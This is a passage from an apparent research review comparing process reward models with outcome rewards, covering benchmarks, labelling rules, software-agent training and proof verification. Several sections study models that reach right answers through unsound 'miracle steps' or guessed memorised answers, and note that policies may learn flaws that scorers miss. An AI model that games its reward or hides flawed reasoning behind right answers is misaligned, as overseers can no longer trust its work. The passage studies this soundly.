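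A model can get much better at judging steps but only slightly better at choosing among solutions. TIPS raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score by nearly 25 points. The researchers also had several judges, including this model, choose among eight solutions to each problem from a weak 7-billion-parameter policy. The model chose a correct solution for 72.8% of the problems before TIPS and 73.3% afterwards. Majority voting solved 67.8%, and 78.1% had at least one correct solution among the eight.

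These results support having models check steps but weaken the case for buying step labels. A developer may be able to train a good judge on outcome labels if the model already reasons well.

### Long reasoning and corrected mistakes

A reasoning model such as R1 first writes a long draft, with false starts and revisions, and then a tidy final response. Most PRMs were trained only on tidy solutions. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM to score drafts by R1 and a Gemini model for the same 1,000 problems. The scores for the two models' drafts overlapped heavily, while the scores for their final responses alone separated the models more clearly.

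Inaccurate scores for drafts can harm a model when developers use them to choose its training data. Zou and colleagues had several PRMs each pick 1,000 solutions from a pool of 59,000, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate each set. The model scored 6.7% on AIME 2025 when trained on the Math-Shepherd PRM's picks, compared with 20.0% when trained on a random selection and 33.3% when trained on solutions people had chosen.

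Corrected mistakes are a particular problem for PRMs. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) collected solutions that reached the right answer, some with no mistakes and others with a mistake that the policy later corrected. The table shows how often three 7-billion-parameter PRMs classified these solutions as correct.

| PRM | No mistakes (%) | Corrected mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
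| Qwen | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd | 79 | 27 |

Whether a low score here is an error depends on the labelling rule. If every step after the first mistake counts as wrong, a PRM should reject these solutions. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, which suits long reasoning better, a step that builds on a mistake is wrong, but a step that fixes it or starts a sound new approach is correct. In the pencil problem, "120 − 72 = 58" would still be wrong, but "wait, that should be 48" and the steps that build on it would be correct.

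They trained a PRM on 1.7 million samples that a language model had labelled using this rule. When it chose among 64 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems was 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the next-best PRM. On AIME 2024 it only tied for first, at 26.7%. The 7-billion-parameter policy was much weaker than R1, so the test doesn't show whether the new labels would help a strong policy.

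Another remedy is to show the PRM the steps that follow the one it is scoring. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that a judge that couldn't see later steps located the first mistake correctly in only 49.2% of cases and put it at the wrong step in 37.6%. Showing the judge the later steps cut wrong placements to 15.7%, largely because it no longer marked useful detours as errors. But a system searching one step at a time then has to complete each candidate solution before the judge can score the step. The 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM scores 75.8 on ProcessBench, still well below R1.

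Hard questions alone seem to cause PRMs less trouble. *TRIM* (2026) tested Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM on AIME solutions by a model with only 3 billion parameters. Given a random right solution and a random wrong one, the PRM would score the right one higher about 84% of the time. It did better on easier tests, but 84% is still far above chance.

### Finding the mistakes of strong models

Two benchmarks test judges on the work of strong models. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions by R1, QwQ and a Gemini model, averaging about 4,400 tokens. The judge has to find every section that contains an error. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 200 answers by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly to open-ended olympiad problems. Experts spent over 500 hours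 labelling their 1,860 steps. One of the benchmark's tasks, like ProcessBench's, is to find the first mistake.

| Judge | ProcessBench | DeltaBench | Hard2Verify, first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 26.4 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 28.4 | 45.4 |

R1 clearly beats the PRMs on ProcessBench, but the smaller PRM does slightly better than R1 on DeltaBench. R1 was also 36% worse at judging its own solutions than those of other models, which may partly explain why self-scoring helped so little on hard problems. He and colleagues found that prompted judges got worse as solutions got longer, while the PRMs did not, because they score one section at a time. The PRMs' results are rough, however, because He and colleagues counted a section as wrong if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average, and a better cutoff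 might have found more mistakes.

The larger PRM and R1 each scored about 40 points lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, whose solutions mostly come from weaker models. The weaker judges approved nearly every step. GPT-5 did much better, at 69.7, so strong models' mistakes can be found. These scores are from 2025, and newer judges probably do better. But the results suggest that a PRM has to improve along with the policy it checks, and that step scores can still be useful even if an old PRM fails to help a new policy.

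### Gains on harder problems and with stronger policies

According to an older argument, judging steps should become more useful as problems get harder. Judging a step is often easier than finding a solution, so a PRM might keep working on problems that are too hard for people to label. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training policies and reward models on the three easiest levels of MATH and evaluating them on all five. Weighting a vote among solutions by the reward model's scores beat plain majority voting, and by more on the two hardest levels. Even a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved the results of a 34-billion-parameter policy, although *Math-Shepherd* had found that pairing a small reward model with a large policy did worse than majority voting.

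The gains in policy training were smaller. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of training a policy. One used only easy questions and rewarded only final answers. The other used all questions and had a PRM score the steps, which was the only source of reward on the hard questions. The PRM raised overall accuracy from 32.2% to 34.0%, but accuracy on the harder levels rose only from 15.3% to 16.0%. All of these policies were weak by current standards. The best result on the 500 MATH problems was 52.5%, and that took 1,024 samples per problem. The experiment therefore shows that a PRM can help with harder problems, but it doesn't show whether a PRM can help a stronger policy.

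Zou and colleagues offer more direct evidence with ReasonFlux-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter PRM they trained for long reasoning. For training, each step in a draft gets a score that combines a grade from GPT-4o with measures of how closely the step matches the final response and the previous step. The PRM also learns to score whole solutions. To produce those training scores, GPT-4o extracts a solution's general strategy, another model tries to solve the problem by following it, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed.

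They then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies, each with and without this PRM. One was an ordinary Qwen model, and the other had been trained to imitate R1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary Qwen, answers only | Ordinary Qwen, with PRM | R1 imitator, answers only | R1 imitator, with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 16.3 | 50.2 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 38.3 | 44.2 |
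| MATH, 500 problems | 73.6 | 77.2 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.7 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 51.6 |

In this experiment, the advantage grew with the strength of the policy. The PRM added an average of 3.8 points for the weaker policy and 5.0 for the stronger one. On MATH, it removed half of the stronger policy's remaining errors but only 14% of the weaker one's. An older Qwen PRM also helped the stronger policy, by about 2 points on average.

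There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The R1 imitator is far weaker than R1 itself. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's grades or the whole-solution score rather than from scoring steps. The baseline also looks weak. DeepSeek reported that the R1 imitator scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 and 92.8% on MATH before any of this training. Either Zou and colleagues tested it under different conditions, or training on answers alone made it worse. If training made it worse, part of the PRM's apparent gain only reverses that loss.

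## Whether the advantage holds outside mathematics

Most of the experiments so far tested PRMs on mathematics, where a reader can usually check a step by calculating. Lightman and colleagues' PRM kept its lead on chemistry and physics exams, but those subjects also involve a lot of calculation. Law and medicine are harder tests, because a step may depend on facts that aren't in the question, and people qualified to label the steps are expensive.

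### Training a PRM on 14 subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tested how well mathematics PRMs work in other subjects. They used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with about 150 test questions in each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions per question. They then took a majority vote, weighting each solution by the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps. With a Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, this improved on plain majority voting by 4.8 points in mathematics, but by only 0.7 points on average in the other subjects.

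Zeng and colleagues then made step labels for all 14 subjects without human labellers. The Llama model wrote solutions to 5,750 training questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model looked for the first bad step in each of about 84,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to fine-tune a PRM already trained on PRM800K, producing VersaPRM. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

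| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen mathematics PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 75.7 | 80.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 |

VersaPRM beat majority voting in every subject, including the seven not shown. The gain was largest in law, at 7.9 points, or about 11 questions. It was smallest in history, perhaps because history had only 81 training questions, compared with 500 for law. VersaPRM also slightly improved DeepSeek-R1's results on the law questions, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test R1 on any other subject.

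One possible explanation is that the PRM had simply got used to the format of MMLU-Pro. To test this, the researchers trained one PRM on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better, even on mathematics, which suggests that the variety of subjects matters.

The labels are less impressive than the results. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the "no mistakes" verdicts and 70% of the "mistake" verdicts. They estimate that about 75% of the solutions have correct labels. They gave the labelling model the right answer to each question and instructed it to reject any step that contradicted that answer. When they removed the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement with the "no mistakes" verdicts fell from 83% to 7%.

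Much of the information in these step labels may therefore come from the final answers. If so, an ORM trained on the answers alone might do as well as the PRM. Zeng and colleagues didn't train one, so their experiment shows that a PRM can be useful outside mathematics but doesn't give a value for T.

### Four reward models under one protocol

Lee and colleagues made the missing comparison by training four kinds of reward model from the same base models and the same pools of solutions: an ORM and a PRM that only output scores, and one of each that writes out its checks.

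In mathematics, the results agreed with OpenAI's. Lee and colleagues trained the reward models on PRM800K and had them choose among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The score-only PRM beat the score-only ORM, and the smaller of two score-only ORMs did worse than majority voting. The PRM and ORM that wrote out their checks both beat the score-only models, with the ORM slightly ahead.

For the 14 subjects, the researchers used a 14-billion-parameter base model and the MMLU-Pro solutions and labels from *VersaPRM*. They tested the reward models on solutions from five policies. The table gives each reward model's accuracy in per cent when choosing among 16 solutions, averaged over five training runs.

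| Policy | Majority voting | ORM, score only | PRM, score only | ORM, written check | PRM, written check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The two score-only models were nearly level, with an average T of +0.2 points over the five policies, compared with +3.7 points for the models that write checks. These figures exclude the cost of the step labels. However, the check-writing ORM's lead depends on ten written checks per solution, which take far longer to run than a single score.

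The PRM with written checks beat both score-only models on solutions from Gemma and from the larger Llama model, so Lee and colleagues are a little harsh in calling it "not competitive". But it never came close to the ORM with written checks.

They then tried the same reward models on three harder or more specialized benchmarks without retraining them. On GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, the ORM with written checks was best. On MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions), both kinds of written check clearly beat both kinds of score. On these two exams, the ORM with written checks beat the PRM with written checks on solutions from SmolLM3 and roughly tied with it on solutions from Gemma. The medical and legal results cover only these two policies because the others did so badly on the exams that their solutions were of little use.

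One result does favour step labels. When the researchers trained each reward model on one subject instead of all 14, both score-only models lost a lot of accuracy, and the ORM lost slightly more. This fits the earlier argument that step labels carry more information per solution, which should matter most when solutions are scarce.

### Long solutions and corrected mistakes

Lee and colleagues think solution length partly explains why step labels help in mathematics but not elsewhere. A PRM's assessment of a solution depends on every step, so one wrongly rejected step can cause it to reject a good solution. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, and its errors are independent, it rejects 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, of good ten-step solutions and 87% of good hundred-step solutions. An ORM assesses each solution only once, whatever its length.

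They also prove a theorem about the error in the logarithm of a solution's score. For a PRM that multiplies its step scores, the expected squared error over H steps is at least

(σ² − 2kρ) × H

Here σ² is the smallest amount of random error that a step adds on average. Errors in two steps can be related only if the steps are at most k apart, and ρ limits how strongly such errors can cancel. The theorem assumes that cancellation is too weak to remove all the new error, so the bracket is positive and the error grows with length. An ORM's error stays below a fixed limit at any length.

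The limit for the ORM follows almost directly from an assumption that its random error doesn't grow with the length of the solution. That seems doubtful, because an ORM also has more to read and judge when a solution is longer. The theorem also covers only the size of the error, not its effect on ranking. A real mistake may lower a score by much more than the accumulated error does, and then the PRM still picks the right solution.

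The measurements partly support the length explanation. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right. Lee and colleagues also correlated the average number of steps in each subject with each reward model's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the PRM with written checks, −0.06 for the score-only PRM, and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the ORMs. With only 14 subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so only the first of these is meaningful.

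Solutions that correct an earlier mistake are a further problem for PRMs, because most are trained on labels that stop at the first mistake or stay negative after it. In ProcessBench, which is all mathematics, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Lee and colleagues treat these as solutions that recovered from a mistake, and both PRMs judged them particularly badly. Larger ORMs did better than smaller ones, but larger PRMs did worse, perhaps because they had learned this labelling rule better.

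The ORMs' accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs weren't just recognizing the right answer.

However, the 15.3% also includes any solution like B to the pencil problem, which corrects nothing. This test counts a PRM as wrong if it rejects solution B, so it can't distinguish a PRM that misses corrections from one that catches trace errors. The test is fair for a developer who only cares about answers.

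### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Score-only PRMs are sensitive to wrong labels, which matters more outside mathematics, where labels usually come from a model. When Lee and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabel the MMLU-Pro solutions, it replaced about 60% of the step labels. With 16 solutions per question from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score-only PRM's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the score-only ORM. The PRM's lead over the ORM was small and nearly disappeared with eight solutions, but it suggests that bad labels were hiding some of the benefit of step supervision.

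The PRM with written checks tolerated flipped labels in mathematics, so its poor results need another explanation. Lee and colleagues attribute them to how they built its training data. They had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write checks of the training solutions and kept only those that agreed with the labels. A check for the ORM had to agree on one verdict, whereas a check for the PRM had to agree on every step up to the first mistake.

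That filter removes long solutions more often, for the same reason that they are hard to score. If a check agrees with each label 95% of the time, it agrees with all of them for 60% of ten-step solutions but only 21% of thirty-step ones. In the actual data, 51% of the checks passed the filter for the ORM and 28% for the PRM. In engineering, where the solutions were especially long, only 13.5% passed for the PRM.

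The PRM's training solutions were therefore much shorter than the solutions it was tested on. Matching the training lengths to the test lengths would require changing each solution by an average of 3.1 steps for the PRM, compared with 0.5 for the ORM. Subjects with a bigger mismatch also tended to show smaller gains, with a correlation of −0.63.

Attempts to fix the mismatch improved accuracy very little. Relabelling the steps or loosening the filter raised the share of surviving checks to about 45%, and the looser filter cut the average mismatch to 2.0 steps. But accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still about five points below the ORM with written checks. The missing long solutions probably explain only part of the gap.

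### Scoring links and repairs

Two later PRMs try to fix these weaknesses. *ContextPRM* (2025) has the PRM judge whether each step follows from the one before. The PRM receives only the question, the previous step and the current step, instead of a long solution. The paper reuses the solutions from *VersaPRM* but has GPT-4o-mini relabel them, with extra attention to gaps in logic. The new labels mark a mistake in 25% of the solutions previously counted as sound.

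In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, this PRM improved on majority voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. The new labels or the new input alone added about one point to VersaPRM's result, while both together added 4.3. Combining them also lowered performance in mathematics by 2.2 points.

In one example, a solution wrongly names biotin as the vitamin needed to break down fatty acids. VersaPRM gave this step a score of 0.98, while the new PRM gave it 0.01. The new PRM gave the next step, which concludes that biotin is essential, a score of 1.00 because it follows from the step before.

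Seeing only one earlier step makes some mistakes harder for the PRM to catch. If step 3 of the pencil problem subtracted from 130 instead of 120, the PRM would have to recount the pencils from the question to notice. The training labels still treat every step after the first mistake as wrong. *ContextPRM* includes no ORM for comparison, so the ORM with written checks may still be better.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* deals with corrected mistakes more directly. Its PRM makes two estimates for each step. The break probability b is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was sound until then, and the repair probability r is the chance that it fixes an earlier mistake. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

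p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

Suppose the reasoning in the pencil problem is certainly sound until "120 − 72 = 58", which has a break probability of 0.9. The probability that the reasoning is sound falls to 0.10. If "wait, that should be 48" then has a repair probability of 0.9 and no chance of breaking anything, the probability rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.91. With a PRM that multiplies step scores, it could never rise back above 0.10.

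The same formula limits the damage from false alarms. With a break probability of 0.02 at every step and no repairs, a good hundred-step solution ends with a score of 0.13. If the repair probability is 0.1 at every step, the score instead settles at 0.1 / (0.02 + 0.1), or 0.83. But repairs can also be falsely detected, which raises the score while a real mistake remains. With the same probabilities, a solution whose score has dropped to 0 would be back at 0.60 ten steps later, even if no one had corrected it.

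Human labels contain few examples of repairs, so the researchers used only a fifth of PRM800K and added three solutions with outcome labels for every one with step labels. An outcome label applies to the last step, but training on it also adjusts the break and repair estimates for earlier steps.

Modelling repairs improved policy training. The researchers used PRM scores only for questions on which every attempt had failed. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for training on final answers alone. Fixing the repair probability at zero reduced accuracy to 63.2%, which removed nearly all the gain. When the PRM guided a search that built solutions one step at a time, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9% without repair modelling. All these tests are in mathematics, so they don't show whether modelling repairs would help in law or medicine.

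### Agents that write software

Software agents take many actions to complete a task, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. Training usually rewards them only for whether the finished program passes hidden tests, so a good early search gets the same reward as a bad later edit. Step rewards therefore seem well suited to these agents, and two studies from September 2026 compare them with success-only rewards in training.

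In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix reported bugs in real software projects. Their method picks up to four decisions in each attempt. For each one, it restores the project to its state at that moment and has the model take a different action, then continue to the end. The original action's advantage is the original result minus the alternative result, so it is +1 if only the original attempt passed the tests and 0 if both passed or both failed.

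They also reran a PRM from *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a learned scorer that judges an agent's intermediate steps against written rubrics. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on three benchmarks, averaged over three runs, and the training time in GPU-hours.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | SWE-rebench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.4 | 31.1 | 27.9 | 188 |
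| Success and rubric PRM | 39.1 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 233 |
| Success and replayed decisions | 41.7 | 35.9 | 32.6 | 321 |

The replay method took far more computing time, so Li and colleagues also let the success-only run continue for 321 GPU-hours. That run reached only 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which gives T = −5.0 at equal training time. It also scored lower than the rubric PRM, which used less time.

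This is nearly the opposite of what Singh and colleagues found in mathematics, where continuations used up most of the budget. In the software experiment, replays took 41% of the GPU time and left time for 4,000 updates instead of 6,304. The success-only run had also almost stopped improving, so its extra updates helped little. The advantage depends on replays using little compute. In a shorter test with one run per setting, the method lost its lead when restoring and replaying a project took four times as much compute.

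Li and colleagues tested whether the extra attempts helped only by producing more successes to learn from. Their comparison method replaced a failed attempt with a successful alternative and then trained in the usual way. With 48 GPU-hours each, success-only training reached 33.3%, the replacement method 34.4%, and the replay method 36.2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving credit to particular actions.

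Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, rewarded visible progress instead. After each change to the code, a separate copy of the project runs the tests. Progress is measured by

share of failing tests now fixed − 0.1 if any working test broke − 0.5 × share of working tests broken

Each action earns the change in this number, scaled down, plus a smaller reward for finding and opening the files that need changing. Earlier actions get part of the credit for later progress. An agent can't increase its total reward by breaking a test and then fixing it, because the penalty for breaking it cancels the reward for fixing it.

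They compared this method with success-only training and their own rerun of the rubric PRM from *SWE-TRACE*. The first two benchmarks in the table involve changing existing projects, such as by fixing bugs, and the last two involve writing a whole project. Scores are averages over four attempts.

| Benchmark | Before training | Success only | Rubric PRM | Test progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.6 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
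| SWE-bench Pro | 30.8 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Doc2Repo | 48.4 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 33.1 |

The fairest estimate of the gain on SWE-bench Verified is 4.4 points, a little less than the table suggests. This is the difference the progress rewards made when Cui and colleagues removed them from their method and kept everything else, which lowered the score to 59.4%. The extra tests for these rewards ran on otherwise idle processors and added about 2 seconds to an attempt that took more than 5 minutes. The trained agent averaged 82 actions per task, compared with 114 after success-only training. Giving the progress rewards too much weight lowered accuracy, as Singh and colleagues had found with step rewards in mathematics.

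These are some of the clearest gains from step rewards in policy training, but the two best methods base their rewards on running tests, whereas process supervision as OpenAI meant it relies on judgments of whether a step is sound. The method in *SWE-MILE* also requires knowing which files a correct fix would change. The rubric PRM is closer to OpenAI's idea. Two groups using different models found that adding it to success-only training raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by between 2 and 3 points.

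It is unknown whether the gains would hold for much stronger agents. Cui and colleagues list a score of 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 5, over 30 points above their best agent. There is also less evidence for agents that use the web. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) describes a PRM called Web-Shepherd, which predicts how useful each step is when an agent navigates websites. The paper adapts the idea to software as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs fewer resources.

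## Whether step checking helps where a right answer can hide wrong reasoning

Nearly all the comparisons so far measured the tax T in right answers or passed tests. Someone who wants a sound argument would count solution B to the pencil problem as a failure, and by that standard it could be outcome rewards that reduce capability. The two standards can give very different scores. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 3 mini found the right answer to 71.5% of a set of inequality problems, but scored only 6.0% when its steps also had to be right.

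The gap between right answers and valid proofs also varies a lot between models. Experienced olympiad contestants marked over 5,000 proofs by language models for *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). On recent competition problems with a final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were right about equally often. But only 59.5% of o3's right answers came with a valid proof, while Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8% when the proof also had to be valid. We can't infer the effect of outcome rewards from this comparison, because the two models differ in much more than their rewards.

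### Miracle steps

Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 9,000 problems, rewarding only right final answers, and then looked for what Uesato and colleagues call trace errors. The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the solutions and drafted a list of ways wrong reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then read the solutions themselves and sorted the flawed ones into six types.

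A miracle step is a jump to a correct result that the preceding steps don't support. In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. The annotators counted 21 miracle steps among 131 flawed solutions. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was a missing check, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Many of these solutions would need only an extra line to be sound, so the 131 include lapses in rigour as well as serious errors.

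Human labelers judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of the model's 403 right answers (38%). Yuan and colleagues used these labels to test an automatic judge.

To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers had the model answer each problem without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model remembers some answers from pretraining and jumps to them when its derivation fails, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. A check of the final answer alone rewards a jump to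 the right answer as much as a real derivation.

Yu and colleagues found something similar outside mathematics. In 18 of their 40 tasks, cutting the trained model's reasoning short barely changed its answer. On those of these tasks where a second model couldn't follow the reasoning, training the model to answer directly gave similar accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues also tested four leading 2025 models on 32 problems, chosen because every right answer they had seen from their own small model came from unsound reasoning. The rates below are therefore probably much higher than on ordinary problems.

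| Model | Right answers | With unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 |

The annotators found o4-mini's solutions so brief that they were hard to assess, which may have raised its count.

### Rewarding solutions against a rubric

Yuan and colleagues then trained the same base model with a rubric in place of the answer check. Gemini wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, designed to accept any valid method. Gemini's prompt included a sample scheme for proving that four points form a square. It gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. A second 4-billion-parameter model learned to apply these schemes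 from examples that Gemini had marked, and the score it gave was the policy's only reward.

The table shows results on AIME 2024 when each model had 1,024 attempts at every problem. Gemini judged whether the reasoning was sound.

| A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt has | Answer reward (%) | Rubric reward (%) | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 57.9 | 83.9 | −26.0 |
| the right answer and sound reasoning | 26.7 | 62.6 | −35.9 |

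The rubric did better by both standards, and its lead was larger when the reasoning had to be sound. But T here is measured at an equal number of updates and doesn't count Gemini's work or running the scorer. Few users would make 1,024 attempts, so the human labels, which cover four attempts per problem, give a better idea of ordinary use.

| Human verdict | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
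| Right answer, sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Right answer, unsound reasoning | 152 | 153 |
| All right answers | 403 | 457 |

The rubric produced 54 more right answers and 53 more sound ones. The number of unsound right answers didn't fall, and although their share fell from 38% to 33%, that drop is small enough to be due to chance.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main result, a 71% drop in miracle steps, from 175 to 50. Part of the explanation is that the rubric changed which flaws occurred. Slips that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. However, the counts also leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric. A policy trained on rubric scores learns to get full marks, so the counts may miss the flaws that training made harder to detect. Such flaws do exist, since 17.6% of the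 solutions that got the top score from the trained scorer were unsound.

It's also unclear how much the rubrics contributed. They contain a much stronger model's knowledge of how to solve each problem, while the other policy learned only from an answer key. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of checking steps.

### Evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning

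The theorem by Wen and colleagues predicts that outcome rewards make sound reasoning more common as long as it leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. They developed it in response to earlier research suggesting that outcome training only made models quicker to find solutions they could already write. In that research, base models caught up with their outcome-trained versions when both were given many attempts at each problem.

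Wen and colleagues argue that the base models were often guessing. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought is correct as well. If s of n sampled solutions meet both conditions, it equals

1 − ways(n − s, K) / ways(n, K)

where ways(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b solutions from a. Take the four solutions to the pencil problem. B and C have the right answer, but only C is sound. With two attempts, Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.50.

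They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on final answers. On Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model and then moved ahead. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The lead was largest on AIME 2025, which came out too late for the base model to have memorized its answers. The difference was less clear on two easier mathematics benchmarks, and the trained model did not improve on the base model on a benchmark with many physics problems.

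The main weakness is that a model judged the solutions. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ran it several times on each solution, and reported results for three ways of combining its verdicts. They also read some solutions themselves, concentrating on problems where the base model had a few right answers and the judge had rejected all of them. That tests whether the rejections were fair, but it can't reveal flawed solutions that the judge accepted.

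Even a low rate of wrong acceptances matters when a model makes many attempts. If a judge accepts 3% of unsound solutions and a model writes 20 unsound solutions to one problem, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 46% (1 − 0.97^20), assuming its mistakes are independent.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested what appears to be the same 8-billion-parameter model on competition proofs. It judged 70.7% of them correctly, compared with 90.4% agreement between human judges. About 64% of the proofs were invalid, so rejecting every proof would have scored nearly as well. A majority vote over five runs reached only 71.3%, which suggests that the model tends to repeat its mistakes and that repeated judging is a weaker safeguard than one might expect. Checking a solution to an AIME problem is probably easier than checking a full proof, however.

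Wen and colleagues ran one test that relies much less on the judge. They fine-tuned the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of outcome training, and solutions from later stages generally raised its accuracy more. Imitating the final model's solutions nearly reproduced that model's accuracy. Even solutions in which the judge had found errors became more useful as outcome training went on. This is good evidence that the solutions improved, though the test again measures their quality by right answers.

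*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), a narrower study, found that outcome training made the steps of grade-school solutions more consistent with one another, but cautions that a solution with consistent steps can still be invalid.

The results from Wen and colleagues are compatible with those on miracle steps. Wen and colleagues compare outcome training with no outcome training, while Yuan and colleagues compare it with a reward for the reasoning. Outcome rewards can improve reasoning and still leave a lot of it flawed. After 400 training steps in Wen and colleagues' run, only about 70% of the right answers to a typical mastered question were backed by sound reasoning. A judge of the reasoning could still separate those solutions from the flawed ones.

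### Training a model to write proofs

Final-answer rewards fail more completely on proofs. If a problem asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, every attempt ends in the right conclusion because the problem states it. Grading only the conclusion would give every attempt the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing.

Skill at finding answers also doesn't carry over reliably to proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) took models that did very well on AIME and tested them on the six proof problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Most scored below 5%, and none scored above 30%.

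Later that year, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, described how DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language. They started by training a verifier. They collected 17,503 proof problems, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then grade it, for a reward of

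1 − |its grade − the mathematicians' grade|

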